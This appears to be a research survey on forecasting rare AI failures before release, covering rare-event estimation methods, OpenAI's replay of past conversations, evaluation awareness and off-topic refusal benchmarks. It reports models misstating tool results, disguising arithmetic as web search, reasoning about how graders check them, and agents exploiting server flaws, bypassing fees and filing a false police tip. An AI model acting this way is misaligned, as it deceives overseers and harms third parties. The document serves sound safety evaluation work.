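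A smaller experiment is closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 whole replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast was above 50% three times in four. Finding the key word in a reply doesn't prove that the instructions would work, though.

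For misaligned choices, a forecast would be most useful when no system prompt in the test made the model more likely than not to choose the misaligned option. The advantage over the bell curve was smallest in those cases, with an average error of 0.14 on the ordinary probability scale, against 0.18 for the bell curve. A model's answers to two-option questions may also be a poor guide to what it would do with real tools.

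Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to decide whether a red-teamer with a fixed budget should generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

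The largest deployment the researchers simulated had 500,000 prompts, which they reached by reusing some of the 100,000 they had. They argue that forecasting for billions of prompts requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That is true of the plot, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, twice as many as anyone has checked.

### When the prompt is rare

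Wu and Hilton study how often a random prompt makes a model produce one particular token. The model always picks its most likely next token, so the prompt is the only source of randomness.

Their first method is importance sampling. The tester searches for prompts that trigger the token, samples from a distribution $q$ that favours them, and then corrects for having favoured them. If $D(x)$ is the true probability of prompt $x$ and $f(x)$ is 1 when the prompt triggers the token and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

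$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{D(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f(x_i).$$

A triggering prompt that is 1,000 times as common in the sample as in $D$ counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method works if the search reaches every important group of triggering prompts. If it misses a group, the estimate will usually be too low, and if it finds no triggering prompts, the estimate is zero. The tester also has to know $D(x)$ exactly, which is possible for text generated by a formula but not for text that customers type.

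The second method, activation extrapolation, splits the network's final activations for each prompt into two parts: one that directly affects whether the network produces the target token, and the remainder. It then recombines parts from different prompts. A thousand prompts give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original prompts did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. If large values of one tend to occur with particular values of the other, many of the combinations could never occur in practice.

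Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* tested both methods again on the same benchmark, which uses transformers with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The original comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which no developer would have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling, which searches for triggering prompts, often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

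The same paper proposes a third method, multilevel splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event from a series of less rare ones. If each of six steps has a 10% chance given the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The steps here are activations that come increasingly close to producing the token. The estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, but more scattered. The method also relies on a fitted description of the activations, and where the fit was poor, some estimates were much too low.

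The best method depends on whether underestimates or false alarms are worse. Activation extrapolation scored better than the new method when underestimates were penalized heavily, and someone trying to prevent a catastrophe might well accept its false alarms. The reference values are also rough for the lowest probabilities, because they come from about 4.3 billion random prompts, which would yield only around four cases of a one-in-a-billion token.

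*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) goes beyond single tokens from tiny models. It estimates how often prompts from a stated distribution elicit severe behaviour from full-sized models, including commercial ones that outsiders can reach only through an API. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where the researchers could do both, but the paper does not claim to be accurate for much rarer behaviour.

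### When the reply is rare

The simplest way to measure rare replies is to send the same prompt repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* did this with 90 prompts and four models, sampling up to 100 replies to each prompt. It reports that the estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 replies, but that can only be true of fairly common failures, because even 100 replies to one prompt without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

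The calculation also assumes that the replies are independent. The 100-reply tests ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely token, so many of the replies may have been nearly identical.

Angell and colleagues can measure much rarer replies because they apply importance sampling to the replies instead of the prompts. They make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening a direction in its activations associated with refusing. They sample replies from the copy and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model is to write it. If the copy writes a reply with probability 0.02 and the original with probability 0.000002, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

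If the copy is too different from the original, a few replies with huge weights can dominate the result. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models' predictions, or by using the copy to generate only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

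The estimate is reliable only if the unsafe copy writes every kind of harmful reply that the original might write. A failure that has nothing to do with refusing, such as a sudden switch to abuse after an ordinary question, might be no more common in the copy than in the original. The estimate would then probably be too low, and the sample would not show the error. Building the copy also requires access to the model's weights.

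Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from statistical physics that doesn't need an altered model. They used a small model that writes children's stories, gave it one fixed opening, and asked how often the continuation would be very hard to read. Their procedure cuts a continuation at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours harder text. After many rounds, it samples continuations $y$ from a tilted distribution,

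$$p_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\, p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the model's own probability, $\phi(y)$ is the reading-difficulty score, and a negative $\lambda$ favours hard text. Knowing the tilt, the researchers can undo it and recover the original probabilities. For about the same amount of generated text as 4.2 million ordinary continuations, they measured outcomes orders of magnitude rarer. Some of the hardest continuations turned out to be nonsense that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

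This works only with a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Reading difficulty rises gradually, but it is hard to say what would count as halfway to deleting a customer's database. The sampler also has to run long enough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some estimates for the rarest outcomes changed by nearly 100%, and they consider those estimates reliable only to an order of magnitude.

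Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, also sample only from the original model. They periodically shift their sampling budget towards partly written replies that look more likely to end in the failure, using the model's internal states as a guide. If those states show no early sign of a failure, the guidance won't reduce the sampling needed by much.

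### Extrapolating from a less safe version of the model

Developers usually have versions of a model with less safety training, and failures that are rare in the finished model may be common in those. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use such a version in a method they call Logit Path Extrapolation. Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token. The method blends the logits of the two versions,

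$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\, \ell_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, \ell_{\text{unsafe}},$$

and samples each token from the blend. At $\alpha = 1$ the blend is the original model, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the unsafe one. In their experiments with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the share of replies that complied with a harmful request fell roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rose, once that share was below about half.

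Suppose the blend complies 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1% of the time at $\alpha = 0.7$. Compliance falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$, so the line reaches $10^{-3.5}$, or about 1 in 3,200, at $\alpha = 1$. A tester could measure the first two rates with a few hundred replies, but would need thousands to see one failure in the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. They sampled 100,000 replies to each request to find out which ones the model would ever comply with, then measured how well different methods could tell those requests from the rest. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies. This test only measured how well the methods ranked requests by risk, and a method can rank them correctly even if all its probabilities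 are ten times too high.

The method also did better than importance sampling in this test, but the comparison may be unfair to Angell and colleagues. The test's version of importance sampling drew every reply from the fully unsafe model, whereas they tune the strength of the change and blend the unsafe model with the original to keep the importance weights stable.

The estimate depends entirely on the trend being a straight line, and Pernice and Aranguri say that this may not hold in other settings. The forecast will be too high if compliance falls faster as the blend approaches the original model, and too low if compliance levels off. The tester is unlikely to notice either error, because failures near the original model are too rare to measure.

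The same approach could cover rare prompts as well as rare replies. A developer could run the blended model through a complete test in which an automated attacker chooses the prompts, and extrapolate how often the attacker succeeds. Pernice and Aranguri propose this but haven't tried it.

### Checking the methods against known answers

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once in that many samples, so the comparison can't confirm estimates for much rarer failures. Two papers from late 2026 use far better reference data.

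Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the method of Angell and colleagues can't tune the unsafe copy without examples of the failure, and a developer worried about a one-in-a-billion failure may not have any. They instead train the copy using a score for how close it is to the event, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events for which they had independent estimates of the true probability, some as low as $10^{-9}$.

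For the simplest events, which depend on whether particular tokens appear, this method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below $10^{-7}$, even counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, about 95% of the estimates for such rare events were within a factor of 16 of the true probability. When Yang and colleagues ran Dorman and colleagues' method on events rarer than about $10^{-5}$, it produced no examples of them.

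In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) checked whether altered models fail in the same ways as the original. They collected 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from a small Qwen model and searched them for simple features such as a swear word or a Chinese character. This gave them hundreds of real examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000, which they compared with each altered model's replies.

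None of the methods produced realistic replies with little computing. Changing the model's activations, as Angell and colleagues do, or adding a special system prompt produced the behaviour with little computing, but the replies remained unlike the genuine ones however much computing the researchers used. Fine-tuning on genuine examples worked better, but only after about a million runs of the model, most of them to find the examples. Blending an altered model with the original brought very unrepresentative samples much closer to the real ones, which supports that part of Angell and colleagues' method.

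The benchmark measures how realistic the samples are but does not measure how wrong the resulting probabilities would be. Its replies, which are at most 50 tokens long and come from a very small model, may not be typical. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust the smallest estimates that come from altered models.

### The prompts behind each estimate

Even a perfect estimate for one prompt may not apply to a rewording of it. Angell and colleagues asked Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and estimated the chance of a harmful reply at $5 \times 10^{-12}$. For the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. The first figure is too small to check, but the gap would still be very large even if that figure were far off.

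To estimate the risk of failure for a product rather than a single prompt, a tester has to choose a distribution of prompts. Angell and colleagues took 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used the risk estimates for 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so rewordings of the same request almost certainly ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk for entirely new requests would be harder.

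Jones and colleagues made forecasts for prompts that one model wrote from one set of instructions, and they assumed that users' prompts come from the same distribution. They didn't test what happens when this assumption is false. If attackers find a new trick, the riskiest prompts may be ones the fitted line doesn't account for, even if total traffic looks almost the same.

Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small beta test, and refitting the line while the product is in use. Sampling from real conversations would make the test prompts more like what customers type, at least until usage changes.

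## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A developer with a product already in use can take real conversations from it and have the next model answer them. The test inputs are messages that people typed, so nobody has to guess which requests might go wrong. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tried it with conversations from four releases in the company's GPT-5 series and compared the method's forecasts with what happened once each new model was in use.

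### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the current model is GPT-5.2 and the candidate for release is GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Let GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
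4. Add anything important to the list of tracked behaviours, fix the grading instructions for each one, and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the rates.

Because the messages are a random sample, the share of bad replies directly estimates the rate users will see. Prompts chosen for their difficulty can't provide this estimate. To increase coverage, a team can replay more conversations instead of writing more prompts.

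The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. Simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. But because the old model wrote all the earlier replies, the method could easily miss failures that develop over many turns with the candidate, as Bing Chat's did.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and every conversation with an attached file, so the results may not apply to these.

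Of the 20 behaviours tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as misstating what a tool had returned. GPT-5 graded the replies both before and after release. If it missed the same kinds of failure both times, a forecast could look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates were both too low.

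### How the forecasts compared with real use

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 behaviours. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts seven times (54%).

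The two methods disagreed in only five of those cases. The simulation was right in all five, but three concerned extremism and two concerned help with violent wrongdoing, so its advantage comes from just two kinds of content. On extremism, Challenging Prompts had drawn no failures from any of the models, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, little better than chance.

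For the size of a rate, the researchers measured error as a ratio. If the forecast is $\hat r$ and the real rate is $r$, the error is

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r}, \frac{r}{\hat r}\right).$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times the median. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

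| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
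| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast, but the results didn't support it. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

To score a forecast $p$ against $K$ occurrences in $N$ replies, they used the binomial log loss,

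$$-\big(K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big),$$

which is high when the outcome was unlikely according to the forecast. Common behaviours weigh most heavily in the average, and two of them almost cancelled out. The simulation was nearly exact on misstated tool results, where assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. But it forecast less than half the real rate of fabricated facts, on which the old rate was a fairly good guide. Most of the remaining gap came from calculator hacking.

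The simulation was closer than a forecast of "no change" on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. OpenAI argues that developers most need to predict large changes. That is true, but developers don't know in advance which rates will change, and any forecast of no change will look bad on cases selected because something changed. A better argument for the simulation is that it can alert developers to a coming change, which a forecast of no change can never do. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did.

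The simulation also gave better estimates than Challenging Prompts for six of nine behaviours, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence. The researchers disclose that they improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at the outcomes. They also disclose correcting two errors after looking, and both corrections made their method look worse. They report that the simulation's forecasts from before the release weren't significantly better than those of either alternative.

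### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the search would have found the behaviour before users did. Ordinary user messages were enough to bring it out, so no one would have needed to think of a test for it.

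This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it doesn't show how often the search would find rarer behaviours. It was also the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases.

The simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

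A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed after the release, or because the test environment didn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also let GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations in the test environment. Let $F$ be the forecast from the old conversations, $S$ the rate when GPT-5.4 replays the new ones, and $R$ the real rate. Then

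$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{R}.$$

$F/S$ measures the effect of changed traffic, because the model and the environment are the same and only the conversations differ. In $S/R$, the model and the conversations match, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. The two errors can cancel, making the forecast right by luck. For example, this happens if changed traffic doubles the estimate and the environment halves it.

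The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that processed the replayed conversations differently from real ones, which they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should be considerably better. But the breakdown compares traffic from two similar models released a few months apart, and changes in traffic could have a much larger effect when a new model lets people do something new.

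Rates also varied while a single model was in use. For a typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated the system prompts during that time. The researchers had based their forecasts on conversations from a long period, hoping to cover more kinds of use and smooth out seasonal differences, but they now think using only the most recent conversations may work better.

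### Whether the model recognises the test

OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations that rely on a model's behaviour.

Copies of GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts into tests and real use. They recognised nearly every conventional test, including coding benchmarks and competition mathematics, but labelled only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

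Williams and colleagues also had monitors read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. One looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, and another looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model's overseers check or grade it.

| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
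| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

For replayed conversations, all three figures were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. A commenter on a forum version of Williams and colleagues' paper says that models also start to treat a conversation as a possible test when something unexpected happens, such as a tool returning an error or a file having changed since the model last read it.

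This evidence is incomplete because the replays had GPT-5.2 continue conversations that it had started itself. In a real forecast, the candidate model continues conversations containing another model's replies, and it might detect that it didn't write them. A more capable model might also detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Agents and live systems

Agents edit files, send requests and fill in forms, whereas a chatbot's reply usually changes nothing outside the conversation. If an unreleased model repeats an agent's past work with real tools, it could cause the harm the test was supposed to predict.

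Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by models with access to live websites. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, or got around a token or fee requirement for accessing data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

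Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who first learned of it from Anthropic in October.

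The instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that they didn't rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions can have gaps, just as a list of test prompts can. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

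Other testers have had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer runs its tests that way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

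OpenAI's alternative is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the candidate asks to run a command or open a page, the second model writes a plausible result. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, with four aids:

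- the original transcript, so that an identical request can get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside connection;
- a searchable collection of past tool requests and results;
- read-only access to network services.

The transcript also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a service outage. These faults are worth keeping because models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

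To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also built on GPT-5.4, the same conversation opening with a real ending and a simulated one, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about as often as it would have by guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the judge, so the judge wasn't weak, but a different one might notice things it missed.

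OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is encouraging, but a model that tends to repeat its earlier steps is the easiest to simulate. The original transcript is less useful when the candidate model takes a very different route, as a more capable agent often will. The tasks came only from employees, and only from cases where OpenAI had a full record of the code. A customer's agent that books flights or answers email would need a different simulation.

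### Using public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat conversations could be used instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each respond to 100,000 of them. The predicted rates of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat results correctly showed which would misbehave less, compared with about half for guessing.

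That is better than one might expect from conversations that are two to three years old and often very short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. It also reports that WildChat even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real-world rate.

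Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, which makes it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which covered more models than the paper, the forecasts' average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

WildChat works much less well for behaviour that depends on tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected to agents, including misstated tool results and false claims of finished work. The difference was statistically significant, and it makes sense because few WildChat conversations involve an agent. But the figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6, since those six make up most of the eight misalignment behaviours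 in the average. They may have averaged the errors in different ways.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different companies. GPT-5.4 read replies from 15 models to 10,000 of the conversations and flagged anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial alignment tests, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Petri tests for dangerous behaviour such as deception and undermining oversight. The agreement might mean that ordinary conversations reveal serious problems too, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures such as made-up facts may drive much of both scores. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

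### Failures too rare to replay

Replaying conversations finds a failure only if the sample contains a message that triggers it. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears in a replay of one million is $1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^6}$, or just under 10%. The developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

The failure may have to appear more than once before anyone notices it. If noticing it takes ten occurrences, as Williams and colleagues assumed in their audit of real traffic, a 95% chance of finding it would require about 157 million conversations. OpenAI says its current method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

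The researchers suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the resulting bias, as in importance sampling. OpenAI still uses red-teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

### Old conversations and new uses

Seegmiller and Preum found that the gap between earlier and later prompts in WildChat widened as more time passed. In a small sample they read, the earlier prompts were mostly casual and exploratory, while the later ones tended to be longer, with detailed instructions about format. One early user asked for sentences containing the word "impartial". A later user gave the chatbot a set of rules for writing prompts for Midjourney, an AI image generator.

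The drift hurt the small models that Seegmiller and Preum trained on old prompts. On prompts from the eighth of 12 periods, a model trained on only the first four lost 53% of comparisons, and won 30%, against a model trained on data up to that point. Yet Williams and colleagues got useful forecasts from years-old WildChat prompts. The two findings are compatible because training a model on old messages is different from testing one on them. Tests on old messages may still show roughly how often a model invents facts, even if those messages are a poor guide to what users want today.

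A developer can correct for some changes in traffic by reweighting the old conversations. If coding questions are likely to double from 10% of traffic to 20%, the developer can give them twice the weight and the other conversations slightly less. But if the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, the old conversations may contain no requests for it, in which case reweighting can't produce an estimate of how the model will handle them.

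Let $w$ be the share of traffic that the new use will make up. If the failure rate is $r_{\text{old}}$ on the familiar uses and $r_{\text{new}}$ on the new one, the overall rate after release is

$$(1-w)\,r_{\text{old}} + w\,r_{\text{new}}.$$

The replay estimates only $r_{\text{old}}$. Suppose it correctly finds 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the new use then makes up 2% of traffic, with the model failing in 1% of those conversations. The familiar uses contribute 9.8 failures per 100,000 conversations and the new one contributes 20, so the real rate is about three times the forecast. Replaying ten times as many old conversations would make the estimate of $r_{\text{old}}$ more precise, but the forecast would still be too low by the same factor.

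People who had learned that the old model couldn't handle long tasks had probably stopped asking for them, so recent conversations may not include even failed attempts. Other changes to the product can also leave gaps. For example, if a developer has just connected a chatbot to people's calendars for the first time, the chatbot couldn't have deleted an appointment in any of the old conversations.

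When testers write prompts for the uses they foresee, they are again guessing what people will ask. Sheahan argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) that some unknown failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A limited release can reveal the first of these before most customers have access, and OpenAI's staff found new failures in its long-running model this way. However, early users may not be typical of later ones.

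Checking a forecast soon after release doesn't show whether it will stay accurate as people learn what the new model can do. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real rates between 7 and 21 days after its release, so their comparison excludes any use that people took longer than three weeks to discover.

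## Products limited to one subject

A developer can build a product to refuse most uses instead of trying to foresee them all. A hospital's booking assistant, for example, doesn't need to discuss tax or military history. If it reliably refused such questions, its developers could focus on testing its answers about appointments. But people can still type anything, so the refusals have to work on inputs nobody has tried.

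### Whether assistants stay on topic

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models keep to an assigned task. They wrote system prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants, for jobs such as banking help and booking medical appointments. Each prompt sets out what the assistant may and may not do and gives a stock reply for everything else. In English, every assistant received 50 permitted requests and 3,351 off-topic ones taken from a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

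The assistants also received a disguised version of each off-topic question, rewritten by a language model to sound like part of the job. One question was to convert 8 and 2/4 to an improper fraction. In the disguised version, someone doing a compliance audit needs a customer's "mixed-number transaction" converted, and the medical booking assistant replies 17/2.

Let $A$ be the share of proper requests that a model accepts, and $R$ the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

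$$\frac{2AR}{A+R},$$

which is low if either number is low. A model that answers everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses everything. But a model that falls for every disguise can still score 67% if it makes no other mistakes. The table shows some of the English results, for models that are now out of date.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
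|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8% |

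Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models are highly unsafe by this standard, but that description fits the open models much better than Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They add that a high score isn't enough, and show that a further disguise got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer an off-topic coding question.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of the disguised questions but hardly any of the plain ones. A tester who ran only the disguised questions, because they are harder, would have wrongly concluded that the model also refuses the plain ones.

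Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect. It raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model's score from 65.1% to 88.6% but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 71.6% to 34.2%.

One mistake also made others more likely. After Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human resources assistant, answered one disguised question, its refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8% on other disguised questions and from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain ones. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would miss this effect.

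The off-topic questions are harmless, and a bank loses little if its chatbot simplifies a fraction. Lei and colleagues argue that a model which answers a forbidden but harmless question can't be trusted with more complex rules. That is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test whether the same models break rules that matter more, such as a ban on revealing customers' records.

### Reminding the model of its task

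Lei and colleagues suspected that the latest message was weakening the model's adherence to its system prompt, so they tried adding a reminder after the user's words. It begins "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". The effects varied widely:

| Model | Score | Disguised off-topic refused | Proper requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% → 95% | 4% → 85% | 99.6% → 98.3% |
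| Qwen-3 30B | 65% → 92% | 24% → 97% | 84.6% → 86.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89% → 92% | 63% → 73% | 99.1% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80% → 71% | 37% → 94% | 96.7% → 56.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 64% → 51% | 18% → 69% | 73.7% → 37.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B gained 41 percentage points from one added sentence. It still answered about 15% of the disguised questions, or roughly 10,000 of the approximately 70,000 in the English test.

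The paper's claim that reminders improve refusals without much loss of helpfulness holds for the first three models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma-3 27B became much less useful. With the reminder, Mistral 24B accepted 80% of proper requests in English but only 19% in Hindi. A team that adds a reminder therefore needs to retest both proper and off-topic requests in every language the product supports.

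A gentler alternative is to have the model restate the user's request in its simplest form before answering, which tends to remove the disguise. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score to 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's to 84%, but lowered Gemma-3 27B's to 58%.

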